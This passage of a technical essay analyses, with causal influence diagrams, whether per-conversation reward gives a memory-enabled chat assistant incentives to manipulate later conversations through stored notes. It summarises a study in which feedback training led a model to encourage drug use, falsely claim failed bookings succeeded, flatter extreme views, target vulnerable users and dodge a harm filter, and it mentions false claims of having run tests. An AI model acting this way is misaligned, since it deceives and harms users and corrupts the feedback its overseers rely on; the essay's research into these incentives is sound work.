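  '------>(W_1)-------------------------' v
          ^ ^ ^                   .---->(C_2)-----.
  .-------' | '-------.           |               v
  |         |         |         (Q_2)---------->[A_2]
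(Q_1)     [A_1]     (X_1)         ^ \           / |
            |         |           |  \         /  |
            |         |           |   v       v   |
            |         |           |     (X_2)     |
            |         |           |   ^       \   |
            |         '---------. |  /         \  |
            |                   v | /           v v
            '------------------>(H_2)---------->(F_2)-----><R_2>
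                                  ^
(H_1)-----------------------------'
```

The complete graph has 17 nodes and 33 arrows. The table lists them by the node that each arrow enters.

| Node | Type | Arrows in, Monday | Arrows in, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H$, user state | Chance | None | $H_1, A_1, X_1 \to H_2$ |
| $M$, memory store | Chance | None | $M_1, W_1 \to M_2$ |
| $Q$, opening message | Chance | $H_1 \to Q_1$ | $H_2 \to Q_2$ |
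| $C$, memory read | Chance | $M_1, Q_1 \to C_1$ | $M_2, Q_2 \to C_2$ |
| $A$, replies | Decision | $Q_1, C_1 \to A_1$ | $Q_2, C_2 \to A_2$ |
| $X$, user's responses | Chance | $H_1, Q_1, A_1 \to X_1$ | $H_2, Q_2, A_2 \to X_2$ |
| $F$, feedback | Chance | $H_1, A_1, X_1 \to F_1$ | $H_2, A_2, X_2 \to F_2$ |
| $R$, reward | Utility | $F_1 \to R_1$, credited to $A_1$ only | $F_2 \to R_2$, credited to $A_2$ only |
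| $W$, memory write | Chance | $M_1, Q_1, A_1, X_1 \to W_1$ | Not drawn |

Friday has a memory write too, but nothing in a two-conversation graph depends on it.

$M_1$ and $H_1$ have no parents, so the diagram assumes that Monday is the user's first conversation. If the user had also chatted on Sunday, that chat would have affected both the store and the user, so the two would be correlated when Monday began. These models require independent random terms, so the analyst would need to add a node for earlier history with arrows into $M_1$ and $H_1$.

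The table also has no arrow from Monday's replies to Friday's. Some work on influence diagrams assumes "no forgetting", where every decision can draw on all earlier decisions and observations, even without arrows from them. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the limited-memory convention, where a decision can depend on the past only through the arrows. That convention is right for a chat assistant because Friday's model starts with an empty context and receives only $Q_2$ and $C_2$. Under no forgetting, the model would recall all of Monday's exchange even if the user had switched memory off.

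### One decision per conversation, or one per reply

The single node $A_t$ represents all of the assistant's replies in a conversation. But the assistant's third reply usually depends on how the user responded to the second, and $X_t$ comes after $A_t$ in the graph. To avoid a cycle, $A_t$ has to stand for a complete way of replying, which covers what the assistant says first and what it would say next after each possible response.

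The single node keeps the graph small and suits a developer who scores a conversation once, at the end. It also makes the single-decision criteria easier to use. Everitt and colleagues note that a single decision can represent the choice of a policy for a whole sequence of actions.

Using one decision node per reply is closer to much actual training. OpenAI describes rating a response to a prompt, and Meta's hearts attach to individual replies. Wan and colleagues also treat each reply as an action. They explain that when the only reward arrives at the end of the chat, the model struggles to learn which early questions helped later, so they add a bonus after each turn for how much the exchange improved the model's guess about the user. A graph with one decision per conversation can't show these per-turn bonuses, or a note that the model writes early in a chat and reads a few turns later.

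Splitting nodes doesn't always turn the single-node graph into an equivalent per-reply graph. Van Merwijk and colleagues give two conditions under which a split preserves value of information: each new decision must keep every observation that the old one had, and an arrow must link the new decisions. Splitting $A_t$ into an opening reply and a follow-up would satisfy both if each had $Q_t$ and $C_t$ as observations and an arrow ran from the opening reply to the follow-up. But in a real chat the follow-up also depends on the user's first response. That arrow runs from part of $X_t$ to part of $A_t$, and the single-node graph has no arrow from $X_t$ to $A_t$, so the result no longer applies. The per-reply graph is then a different model, and conclusions about what the assistant gains from observing something have to be checked again. The single node is enough for the Monday question as long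 as nothing that happens on Friday counts towards any of Monday's replies.

### Who writes the note

$W_1$ is a chance node even in MemGPT, the system Packer and colleagues built, where the model writes its own notes. The model does this by issuing a function call, which is part of its output and so part of $A_1$, and $W_1$ is the execution of that call. A parser checks the call's arguments before the software runs it, and the model receives any error message. The arrow $A_1 \to W_1$ covers all of this.

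An analyst might prefer to make the memory write a separate decision node, to ask separately about what the assistant says and what it records. The analyst would then have to specify what the model sees when it writes (usually $C_1$ and the transcript, not the whole of $M_1$) and which rewards count when evaluating the note.

A background process is better drawn as a chance node. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes Mem0, a popular memory system in which a prompted, pre-trained language model extracts short plain-text memories from long conversations. The system then consolidates and stores these memories, and retrieves them for new conversations. If nobody trains the extractor on the results, it has no objective in the diagram's sense, however good its notes are.

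If a developer trains the writer by rewarding it for good notes, the writer becomes a second decision-maker, and $W_1$ should then be a decision node with its own utility node. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) notes that multi-agent influence diagrams assign decisions and utilities to different agents. The writer's utility may well belong to a later conversation, since it is hard to tell whether a note is useful until something has read it. Drawing a trained writer as a chance node would hide its incentives, because only decisions have incentives.

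Some systems mix these arrangements. Hermes-Agent lets the agent write notes and also runs a background curator that rewrites entries in the user profile and memory. In tests by Mao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 saved the user's claim in 58.9% of runs under Hermes-Agent and 18.4% under OpenClaw. Since the model was the same, the surrounding software strongly affects whether a claim is saved.

### What the user changes

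Users also edit the store, usually for a reason. They delete a note because it annoyed them, or keep one because the assistant said it would help. Such edits depend on $A_1$, so an analyst can't leave them to the independent random term of $M_2$, though that would be fine for edits made at random.

The fuller treatment adds a node $E_1$ for the user's edits to the store between the conversations. Its parents are $H_1$, $A_1$ and $X_1$, plus $M_1$ and $W_1$ because users react to what they find in the store. An arrow from $E_1$ to $M_2$ creates another route from Monday's replies to Friday's store, through the user's choices. The simpler graph already has a route between those two nodes, so leaving out $E_1$ doesn't hide the channel, but it does matter when estimating how strong the channel is.

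Some edits carry the assistant's exact words into later chats. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a user can save a reply as a source in a project, a folder of related chats and files, and later chats there can use it. OpenAI also warns that deletions and memory updates can take time to propagate, so the assistant may still read the old note in a chat that begins soon after an edit.

### From a thumb to a reward

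The arrow $F_t \to R_t$ can represent rewards based on different sources of feedback. If the developer uses the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the graph is right as drawn, and the user's mood affects the reward directly. If a paid annotator reads the transcript afterwards, $F_t$ depends on $Q_t$, $A_t$ and $X_t$ but no longer on $H_t$, and the annotator's taste is part of the random term.

A reward model, which is trained to predict a rating, removes the user further from the scoring. Han and colleagues built one from a million examples of replies with and without hearts. It learned to estimate the chance of a heart from the reply, the user's latest message and up to ten turns of history. They then trained a chat model using these estimates and scores from reward models for helpfulness and safety. For a reply scored this way, $R_t$ has arrows from $Q_t$, $A_t$ and the earlier part of $X_t$,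 but none from $F_t$. Real users' hearts determined the reward model's parameters beforehand.

An analyst who knows that training uses a reward model should draw the reward model, rather than assume by default that its output is interchangeable with $F_t$. The simpler drawing has some support, because the predictions were good. Across ten versions of the chat model, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the actual heart rate. In a live test, the version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. But a correlation across versions is weak evidence about single replies, and heavy training on the predictions led the model to sign off with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

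Most replies receive no feedback. About 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages got a heart, and Han and colleagues labelled all the others 0. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports that users often give explicit feedback on less than a few percent of interactions, and that dissatisfied users are over-represented. Missing feedback is also hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example that satisfied users often copy factual answers but rarely copy replies in open-ended chat.

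*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) offers a way to draw this, which here means splitting feedback into three nodes: the user's actual opinion, an indicator for whether they gave a rating, and the recorded rating, which depends on the other two. The indicator needs arrows from $H_t$, $A_t$ and $X_t$, and the arrow into $R_t$ now starts at the recorded rating.

The extra nodes matter because an assistant can change which users rate a reply without changing what users think of it. In a hypothetical example, a reply pleases 80% of users, 1% of the pleased users press thumbs-up, and 3% of the rest press thumbs-down.

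- If the developer scores a thumbs-up as 1 and everything else as 0, the average score is 0.008. A cheerful request for a thumbs-up that doubles the rate among pleased users raises it to 0.016.
- If the developer ignores silent users, 57% of ratings are positive, well below the true 80%. The same request raises the figure to 73%.

No user is happier with the reply in either case. A graph with a single feedback node still shows the path from $A_t$ to $R_t$, but it doesn't show that part of the influence bypasses the user's opinion. The case where a user never returns needs the same care, because there is no $R_2$ to average, and scoring the absent conversation as 0 would be a substantive choice by the developer.

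### Three ways to draw it wrong

**Leaving out the user's memory.** If the diagram omits the arrows into $H_2$, the store is the only link between Monday and Friday, and switching memory off appears to separate the two conversations completely. Benthall and Lujan describe a close parallel from economics, in which a consumer decides how much to spend in period 1 and how much to save for period 2. In the standard problem, savings carry everything from period 1 that matters later, so they form a sufficient "bridge" between the periods. If the consumer also forms habits, heavy spending in period 1 makes the same spending less satisfying in period 2, so the bridge has to include the habit as well as the savings. In the assistant's case, the store corresponds to the savings and the user state to the habit.

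The assistant knows less than the consumer, who knows both their wealth and their habit and can work out the best period-2 choice for each combination. The assistant can't see $H_2$, so it has to guess the user's state from $Q_2$ and $C_2$, and the right guess depends on how it behaved on Monday. So although widening the bridge makes the graph correct, an analyst still can't solve Friday's decision separately from Monday's.

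Omitting $H_2$ also distorts estimates. Suppose Monday's flattery adds a note to memory and makes the user warmer, and the average rating on Friday rises from 0.60 to 0.70. An analyst without $H_2$ in the graph would credit the whole 0.10 increase to the note. If 0.07 of it came from the user's warmth, deleting the note would remove only 0.03.

**Drawing memory as one timeless node** $M$, to match how products present it, creates a cycle. The assistant reads from $M$, replies, and causes a write to $M$, which gives $M \to C \to A \to W \to M$. A causal influence diagram can't contain cycles, and the criteria for reading incentives off the graph no longer apply. Deleting an arrow to break the cycle is worse, because it removes either the read or the write.

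Researchers working on recommender systems have faced the same problem. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) deliberately draws loops to show a user's history and the recommendations continually updating each other. This describes the mechanism reasonably well, but the incentive criteria don't apply to such a graph. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) instead unrolls the loop over time. Recommendations and ratings at step 1 change the system's estimate of the user's preferences, and that estimate changes the recommendations at step 2. The separate nodes $M_1$ and $M_2$ unroll the memory loop here in the same way.

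**Counting Friday's reward towards Monday's decision.** Letting one agent maximise the total of $R_1$ and $R_2$ assumes that training credits Monday's replies with Friday's rating. The graph then admits a cross-conversation control incentive however the developer actually trains the assistant. The assumption also puts the graph outside the scope of the criterion from van Merwijk and colleagues, which requires a graph to be soluble. Roughly, this means the decisions can be ordered so that each has an optimal rule that doesn't depend on the rules followed at earlier ones. Neither order works when both rewards are credited to both decisions, because the best replies on each day depend on how the assistant behaves on the other.

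One simple remedy is to label each utility node with the decision it counts for, as the table does, and treat the two decisions as if they belonged to different agents. The other is to analyse one decision at a time. For Monday, the analyst gives $A_2$ a fixed policy, which turns it into a chance node, and also draws $R_2$ as a chance node. This leaves a single-decision graph with $R_1$ as its only utility. The analyst has to get the labels from the training pipeline, because the product's visible behaviour doesn't reveal them.

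### Temporary chats and projects

Some chat modes can be drawn by deleting arrows. A temporary chat loses the arrows around the memory write. The table below also removes its arrow into the training reward because, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, OpenAI doesn't use such chats to improve its models while they remain temporary.

| Where the conversations take place | Arrows to delete | Monday can still affect Friday through |
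|---|---|---|
| Monday in a personalised temporary chat | All arrows into and out of $W_1$; $F_1 \to R_1$ | The user's memory |
| Monday in an unpersonalised temporary chat | The same, and both arrows into $C_1$ | The user's memory |
| Friday in an unpersonalised temporary chat | Both arrows into $C_2$; $F_2 \to R_2$ | The user's memory |
| Monday in a project with project-only memory, Friday outside it | $W_1 \to M_2$, where $M_2$ is the store outside the project | The user's memory |
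| Both in the same project with project-only memory | None, where $M$ is the project's own store | The store and the user's memory |

If the user saves Monday's temporary chat, the arrows around $W_1$ return, subject to the account's settings. People presumably save the chats they found useful, so the decision to save depends on $A_1$. An analyst can include this by adding a node for saving, with arrows into it from $H_1$, $A_1$ and $X_1$ and an arrow from it to $W_1$.

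For projects, the graph needs two stores, one inside the project and one outside. The "default memory" setting gives different graphs on different plans. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, chats inside a project can't refer to conversations outside it, and chats outside can't refer to conversations inside it. On other plans they can, unless the other project uses project-only memory.

Shared projects separate the store from the user's memory almost completely. They always use project-only memory, and a Pro user can invite up to 100 collaborators. Suppose Ana chats in a shared project on Monday and her colleague Ben does so on Friday. $H_1$ is now Ana's state and $H_2$ is Ben's, so the diagram no longer has an arrow between them. Project members can open each other's chats, so Monday's chat can still shape Ben's state if he reads it. If he doesn't, Monday's replies can affect Friday's only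 through the project's store. On personal accounts, OpenAI may train on such a project only if the owner and every contributor allow it, so a single refusal removes the training reward from both conversations.

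## Reading the incentives off the diagram

We can now answer the Monday question by searching the diagram for paths. For this analysis, $A_1$ is the only decision, $R_1$ is the only utility, and $A_2$ and $R_2$ are chance nodes.

### Monday's replies

Exactly two directed paths run from $A_1$ to $R_1$:

$$A_1 \to F_1 \to R_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to X_1 \to F_1 \to R_1.$$

The diagram therefore admits a control incentive on the user's responses, $X_1$, and the feedback, $F_1$, as well as on the reward itself.

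Monday's replies also change the memory write, $W_1$, which changes Friday's store, memory read, replies and rating. They change the user's state on Friday, $H_2$, too, which affects everything the user does that day. None of these routes leads to $R_1$, because no arrow runs from Friday to Monday and none runs from $W_1$ to Monday's rating. Only three of the 12 variables downstream of $A_1$ lie on a path to $R_1$, so the other nine, including $W_1$, $M_2$, $C_2$ and $H_2$, admit no control incentive.

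The definition gives the same result. Suppose the assistant replies to the business plan in whatever way earns the best expected rating. Now swap in the note that some other way of replying, $a$, would have left, and keep everything else as it was. Monday's rating depends on $H_1$, $A_1$, $X_1$ and a random term, and the swap changes none of them. Writing $W_{1,a}$ for the swapped note,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,R_1 \mid q_1, c_1\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,(R_1)_{W_{1,a}} \mid q_1, c_1\,]$$

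for every $a$ and everything the assistant might have read. This holds whatever numbers one attaches to the graph. So if the arrows are right and the reward really is per-conversation, training gives the assistant no reason to store "likes to be agreed with" for Friday's sake.

It may still store the note. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give an example of the difference in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still want to start it if Alice's car were going to burn anyway. On their definition, Bob intends the payout but not the damage to the car, even though he knew the car would burn. They prove that intention in this sense has the same graphical criterion as a control incentive.

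Monday's note is like Alice's car, because the best reply on Monday would be the same even if the product were going to store "likes to be agreed with" whatever the assistant said. The user still gets bad advice on Friday, so a developer should also worry about the almost certain side effects of what an agent intends. Ward and colleagues mention a broader legal notion, indirect intent, that includes these side effects.

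The result also doesn't mean training discourages the note. Suppose two replies would earn the same rating on Monday, but one leads to the note "likes to be agreed with" and the other to "wants reasons with criticism". Per-conversation reward is the same for both, so which note ends up in the store depends on the model's earlier training, its instructions and chance. Flattery could also raise Monday's rating and happen to leave a note that raises Friday's. An observer who saw only the two ratings and the note might well conclude that the assistant had planned the effect on Friday's rating.

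*MONA* (2025) traces paths in the same way for a training method that credits each action only with the rewards for that step, one of which is an overseer's approval. The diagram admits a control incentive on the state that the action leads to and on that step's rewards, but not on later states or rewards. For an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, whose actions are also credited with later rewards, the diagram admits a control incentive on all of these. The chat assistant would be in the same position as the ordinary agent if the developer also credited $R_2$ to Monday's replies, because all 12 downstream variables would then lie on a path to a utility.

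### Friday's replies

For Friday, fix Monday's policy, take $A_2$ as the decision and $R_2$ as the only utility. The memory read now has value of information if it is d-connected to $R_2$ given $Q_2$ and $A_2$. It is, for example along this path:

$$C_2 \leftarrow M_2 \leftarrow W_1 \leftarrow X_1 \to H_2 \to F_2 \to R_2.$$

The user reacted badly to criticism on Monday, and that affected both the memory store and the user's later state. On Friday, the assistant can therefore use the store as evidence about the user. The path connecting the store to the user has a fork at $X_1$, and the assistant has observed nothing that blocks it.

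The store, $M_2$, also has value of control. A directed path runs from it to the reward through the memory read and the replies, because a more accurate store would lead to better-informed replies. But no path runs from $A_2$ to $M_2$, since the store was already in place when Friday's conversation began. The assistant's actions on Friday can change only the next store, which doesn't affect Friday's rating.

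| Variable | Value of control for $A_1$ | Control incentive for $A_1$ | Value of information for $A_2$ | Value of control for $A_2$ | Control incentive for $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, Monday's responses | admitted | admitted | admitted | admitted | ruled out |
| $F_1$, Monday's feedback | admitted | admitted | admitted | ruled out | ruled out |
| $W_1$, memory write | ruled out | ruled out | admitted | admitted | ruled out |
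| $M_2$, Friday's store | ruled out | ruled out | admitted | admitted | ruled out |
| $C_2$, Friday's memory read | ruled out | ruled out | admitted | admitted | ruled out |
| $H_2$, user state on Friday | ruled out | ruled out | admitted | admitted | ruled out |

In the last four rows, the variable affects the reward only for a decision made too late to change it, so changing it at the earlier decision does not increase that decision's reward.

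A hotel where receptionists keep the tips from their own shifts works in a similar way. Monday's receptionist writes in the logbook that the guest in room 12 wants quiet. Friday's receptionist reads this, moves a noisy party to another floor and gets a good tip, none of which goes to Monday's receptionist. A receptionist who worked both shifts would have a reason to keep a good logbook. Under per-conversation reward, however, the developer's training uses Friday's rating to strengthen only what the assistant did on Friday, and not the note it wrote on Monday, even if the same model answered on both days.

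Per-conversation reward gives the assistant no incentive to leave either a manipulative note or an accurate one. A developer who wants good notes has to use other means, such as written instructions, as in MemGPT, or a separate reward for memory operations, though a separate reward creates incentives of its own.

Monday's memory read, $C_1$, fails the test that Friday's passes. The diagram treats Monday as the user's first conversation, so $M_1$ and $H_1$ have no common cause, and nothing connects $C_1$ to $R_1$ given $Q_1$ and $A_1$. The store's contents that day therefore aren't evidence about this user. If the analyst adds Sunday's chat as a common parent of $M_1$ and $H_1$, $C_1$ becomes connected to $R_1$ and can have value too.

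### What remains inside a conversation

The control incentive on $X_1$ and $F_1$ is mostly what the developer wants. An assistant can earn a thumbs-up through these paths by fixing the user's code, but also by praising bad code or falsely claiming to have run tests. The diagram represents all three the same way, since in each case the assistant influences the user's opinion or responses and receives the rating.

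Because $A_1$ covers a whole conversation, the assistant may also gain from planning within it. It could win the user's confidence in the first few replies and then use that confidence to get a better rating at the end.

MemGPT, for example, lets the model edit its core memory partway through a chat and read the edit before its next reply. In a graph with one decision per reply, a path then runs from an early reply through the edit to a later reply and on to Monday's rating, $R_1$, so the edit itself admits a control incentive. The incentive concerns only Monday's rating, but the edit is still in the memory store on Friday.

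Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how far the incentive inside a conversation could push a model. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and let it talk to simulated users played by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations with especially good or bad ratings, updated the model to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely, and repeated the process with the new model. There were four settings:

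- In the therapy setting, users expressed a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the assistant well if it supported them.
- In the booking setting, the assistant's booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they did, they had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings in the same conversation.
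- In the political setting, users asked about contested topics in a way that gave away their own views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The assistant encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had gone through and agreed with extreme political views. In the advice setting, which matches the longer of Monday's two paths, $A_1 \to X_1 \to F_1 \to R_1$, the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful action. This made users more likely to take the action and then give a better rating.

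In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. So the researchers reduced the share of such users in the therapy setting to 2%. The model still learned to encourage them, and it behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It could identify them because the background information in its prompt included a hint that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, though the effect did not depend on that particular hint.

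A memory read can supply the same kind of background. $C_2$ has value of information for a helpful assistant on Friday, and it is equally useful to an assistant that has learned to flatter the people who respond to flattery. An assistant needs no cross-conversation incentive to use $C_2$ this way. However, the researchers wrote the cues themselves, and a real memory store may not separate vulnerable users from others so cleanly.

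The attempted remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each update often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to reveal the problem. For the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

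The study is limited evidence about deployed products because the users were simulated and the models are now old. Conversations lasted one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no more harm than the short runs, which the researchers attributed to their training method. The results therefore concern the arrows inside one conversation and don't show whether a model would learn to use one conversation to prepare for the next.

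Less dramatic evidence from real people supports the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who rate their answers to factual and coding questions. The affectionate sign-offs of Meta's chat model and the flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o update fit the same pattern.

### Does fixing the other day's policy hide anything?

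So far, the analysis has treated each decision separately. Everitt and colleagues warn that this isn't always appropriate, because policies adapt to one another. (Their alternative, treating the whole policy as a single decision, loses track of which decision an incentive belongs to.) In their example, a reinforcement learning system has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. The actor's objective is a good score from the critic, so when analyzed alone it has no incentive to control the state of the world. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, so the actor behaves as if it had that incentive.

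If the diagram is right, the warning barely applies to Monday's replies. $R_1$ isn't downstream of $A_2$, so Monday's reward stays the same however Friday's policy adapts. It would be different if the developer scored Monday's replies with a learned critic that predicted Friday's rating, but then $R_1$ would no longer be a per-conversation reward.

Carey proves a general version of this. When there are several decisions, whether an incentive exists at one of them can depend on the policy at the others. Carey's example is a lock with two dials that opens only at 9 and 9. The setting of the second dial matters if the first is at 9, but not if the first is at 8. An incentive might therefore exist under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, or only under some policy that isn't optimal.

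The weakest claim about an incentive is that some policy for the other decisions would produce it. Carey shows that this claim holds exactly when the single-decision graph, with the other decisions drawn as chance nodes, admits the incentive. So if that graph has no path for the incentive, every stronger claim is ruled out too. The control incentives that the table rules out are therefore ruled out for any combination of Monday and Friday policies.

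The entries marked "admitted" are less certain. A path shows only that the incentive or value would arise under some policy on the other day and some choice of numbers, and the actual policy may not produce it. This matters most for the value of Friday's memory read, which depends heavily on how the assistant behaved on Monday.

### The same note can mean different things

Suppose half of all users dislike criticism. One version of the assistant says "I'll be more supportive from now on" only to users who have objected to criticism, and the background process then stores "likes to be agreed with". On Friday, that note is good evidence about the user. Another version says the same thing to everyone, so every user gets the note and it provides no evidence about any of them. Friday's model may read the same words in both cases, but the best reply is different.

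*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a simpler example of the same thing. The first decision can depend on a coin toss, and the second can depend only on the first choice. The reward is 1 if the second choice matches the coin and 0 otherwise. If the first choice copies the coin and the second copies the first, the reward is always 1. If the second decision can't depend on the first, the highest expected reward is 0.5. The reward is also always 1 if the first choice reverses the coin and the second reverses the first, so the best response to a first choice of "heads" depends on whether the first decision copies or reverses the coin.

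Soluble graphs don't have this problem, and van Merwijk and colleagues give a formal test for them. They add a parent to each decision that stands for its policy, the rule followed there. Here, $\Pi_1$ is Monday's policy and $\Pi_2$ is Friday's. The graph is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that, for each one, the policies earlier in the order are d-separated from the utilities downstream of that decision, given the decision and everything observed when making it.

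With Monday first, the test requires

$$\Pi_1 \perp R_2 \mid A_2, Q_2, C_2.$$

This fails, and it fails in two separate ways. One open path goes through the user:

$$\Pi_1 \to A_1 \to H_2 \to F_2 \to R_2.$$

Monday's policy changes how the user feels on Friday. The assistant can't observe $H_2$, and neither $Q_2$ nor $C_2$ lies on this path, so nothing blocks it, and switching memory off wouldn't block it either.

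The other path goes through the note:

$$\Pi_1 \to A_1 \to W_1 \leftarrow X_1 \to H_2 \to F_2 \to R_2.$$

$W_1$ is a collider, which would normally block the path, but the assistant has read $C_2$, a descendant of $W_1$, so the path is open. As with the burglar alarm, the note could have come from either of two causes, the user's reaction or the assistant's habit of promising support to everyone, and knowing the habit changes what one can infer about the user from it. Even if users forgot everything the assistant said on Monday, so that there were no arrows from $A_1$ and $X_1$ into $H_2$, a similar path would still reach Friday through $H_1$, because a user who disliked criticism on Monday probably dislikes it on Friday.

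With Friday first, the test requires $\Pi_2$ to be d-separated from both rewards given $A_1$, $Q_1$ and $C_1$. This fails because the path $\Pi_2 \to A_2 \to F_2 \to R_2$ is open. Neither order passes the test, so the graph is insoluble.

This last failure comes from pooling the two rewards. If $R_2$ doesn't count for Monday, an analyst can work out Monday's best policy without knowing Friday's as long as $\Pi_2$ is d-separated from $R_1$, and it is. The analyst can then use Monday's policy to work out Friday's, but still can't work out Friday's on its own. Strictly speaking, the two decisions now belong to different agents, a case that van Merwijk and colleagues leave to future work.

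Some extra observations would make even the pooled graph soluble. If Friday's model could observe the user's state directly, both paths would be blocked at $H_2$, and it wouldn't matter how the user came to be in that state. Nobody knows how to provide that observation, so a more realistic option is to give the model the full record of Monday's conversation ($Q_1$, $A_1$ and $X_1$). The paths through the user and through the note are then both blocked at $A_1$. The record shows whether the user objected to criticism or the assistant raised the subject itself, so the model no longer has to infer which happened.

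The relevant part of the record has to reach the model's context, and a long history usually won't all fit, so making old chats searchable, as MemGPT and Claude do, isn't quite enough.

Insolubility also matters in practice when a developer changes the model. If a new model is released on Wednesday, Friday's assistant will read notes that the old model helped to produce. Even if a test showed that memory improved ratings under the old model, the same notes might not help the new one, and the new model's notes might not be as useful.

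### What the theory covers, and checking the results by computer

Van Merwijk and colleagues give a complete criterion for value of information in soluble graphs. If their test doesn't rule out value for a chance node, the node has value under some choice of numbers for the graph. For insoluble graphs like this one, the strongest known test can show that some observations are useless, but it is an open question whether it finds all of them. Carey, Lee and Evans proved that one of its conditions is necessary for a wide class of graphs and left the others open.

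Control incentives have received less attention. Van Merwijk and colleagues listed them as future work in 2022. Carey's 2024 result can rule incentives out, but it is complete only for the weakest kind. Nobody appears to have published a complete criterion for the stronger kinds since. This gap doesn't affect the Monday question, because the answer depends on the absence of a path. It would matter to someone who found a path and wanted to know whether the incentive exists under every optimal policy.

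An analyst can check the single-decision results with PyCID, an open-source Python library for causal influence diagrams that Fox and colleagues released in 2021. The analyst enters the 33 arrows, marks one decision and one utility, and leaves every other node as a chance node. One run uses $A_1$ as the decision and $R_1$ as the utility, and the other uses $A_2$ and $R_2$. The library implements the value-of-information criterion, which should show that $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $C_2$ can have value for the decisions that observe them and that $C_1$ can't.

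Any graph software can check the control incentive criterion. The nodes that meet it are the utility itself and every node that is both a descendant of the decision and an ancestor of the utility. The Monday run should return $X_1$, $F_1$ and $R_1$, and the Friday run $X_2$, $F_2$ and $R_2$. If either run returns $W_1$ or $M_2$, either someone has mistyped an arrow or the product has a connection that this diagram lacks.

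Van Merwijk and colleagues also extended PyCID's value-of-information test to diagrams with several decisions. Their proof assumes a soluble graph, so their theorem does not guarantee that an observation can have value in the two-decision version of this diagram, even when the test finds that it can.

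## Extra edges that would create a cross-conversation incentive

Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a recipe on Friday. The assistant should have stored the allergy, but under per-conversation reward, Monday's rating is the same whether it did or not. *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (Ke, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a memory's usefulness is often unknown when it is stored. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) observes that an early note may matter only for a much later question, so there is no direct evidence of most notes' quality.

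A developer who wants good notes therefore has a reason to let events after the write count towards Monday's decision. In the diagram, this adds an arrow that continues the path from the note to one of Monday's utilities. The drawing shows the path through the memory store and four places where such an arrow could attach.

```
[A_1]-->(W_1)-->(M_2)-->(C_2)-->(A_2)-->(F_2)-->(R_2)
          :       :               :               :
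          4       3               2               1
          v       v               v               v
        (X_1)   <R_1>           (F_1)           <G_1>
```

The numbered arrows are new. $G_1$ is a new utility node for the total credited to Monday's replies in training when that total includes more than $R_1$. Existing arrows lead from $X_1$ and $F_1$ to $R_1$.

The table applies the control incentive criterion to each addition, with $A_1$ as the decision. It leaves out $X_1$, $F_1$ and $R_1$, which admit a control incentive even without the additions. $B$ stands for whether the user comes back, and $V_1$ for the part of the memory write that the user sees during the chat.

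| Addition | New arrows | Variables that newly admit a control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Friday's reward counts for Monday | $R_1, R_2 \to G_1$ | $W_1, M_2, C_2, H_2, Q_2, A_2, X_2, F_2, R_2$ |
| 1b. A prediction of Friday's reward counts | $R_1, Q_2, C_2 \to G_1$ | $W_1, M_2, C_2, H_2, Q_2$ |
| 1c. The user's return counts | $H_2 \to B$; $R_1, B \to G_1$ | $H_2, B$ |
| 2. The user rates Monday after Friday | $H_2, A_2, X_2 \to F_1$ | $W_1, M_2, C_2, H_2, Q_2, A_2, X_2$ |
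| 3. A grader reads the store | $M_2 \to R_1$ | $W_1, M_2$ |
| 4. The user sees the write | $A_1 \to V_1 \to X_1$ | $V_1$ |

### Later reward credited to earlier replies

The most direct change is to credit Monday's replies with

$$G_1 = R_1 + \gamma R_2,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much Friday counts. At $\gamma = 0$ this is per-conversation reward again. At any higher value it is the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning, applied to a series of conversations instead of one. It completes the path

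$$A_1 \to W_1 \to M_2 \to C_2 \to A_2 \to F_2 \to R_2 \to G_1,$$

and also a path that bypasses the store, $A_1 \to H_2 \to F_2 \to R_2 \to G_1$.

The assistant now gains from controlling anything that affects Friday's rating. The new objective favours whichever note, "likes to be agreed with" or "wants reasons with criticism", leads to the higher rating on Friday. It can also favour accepting a worse rating on Monday. Honest criticism of the business plan might lose the assistant a thumbs-up that day, but Friday's rating could more than make up for it if the user fixes the plan and returns grateful, so the incentive doesn't always favour flattery.

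Waiting for Friday's reward is slow, so a developer might instead use a critic trained to predict it. If the critic reads Friday's opening message and memory read, Monday's replies earn

$$G_1 = R_1 + \gamma\,\hat{R}_2(Q_2, C_2).$$

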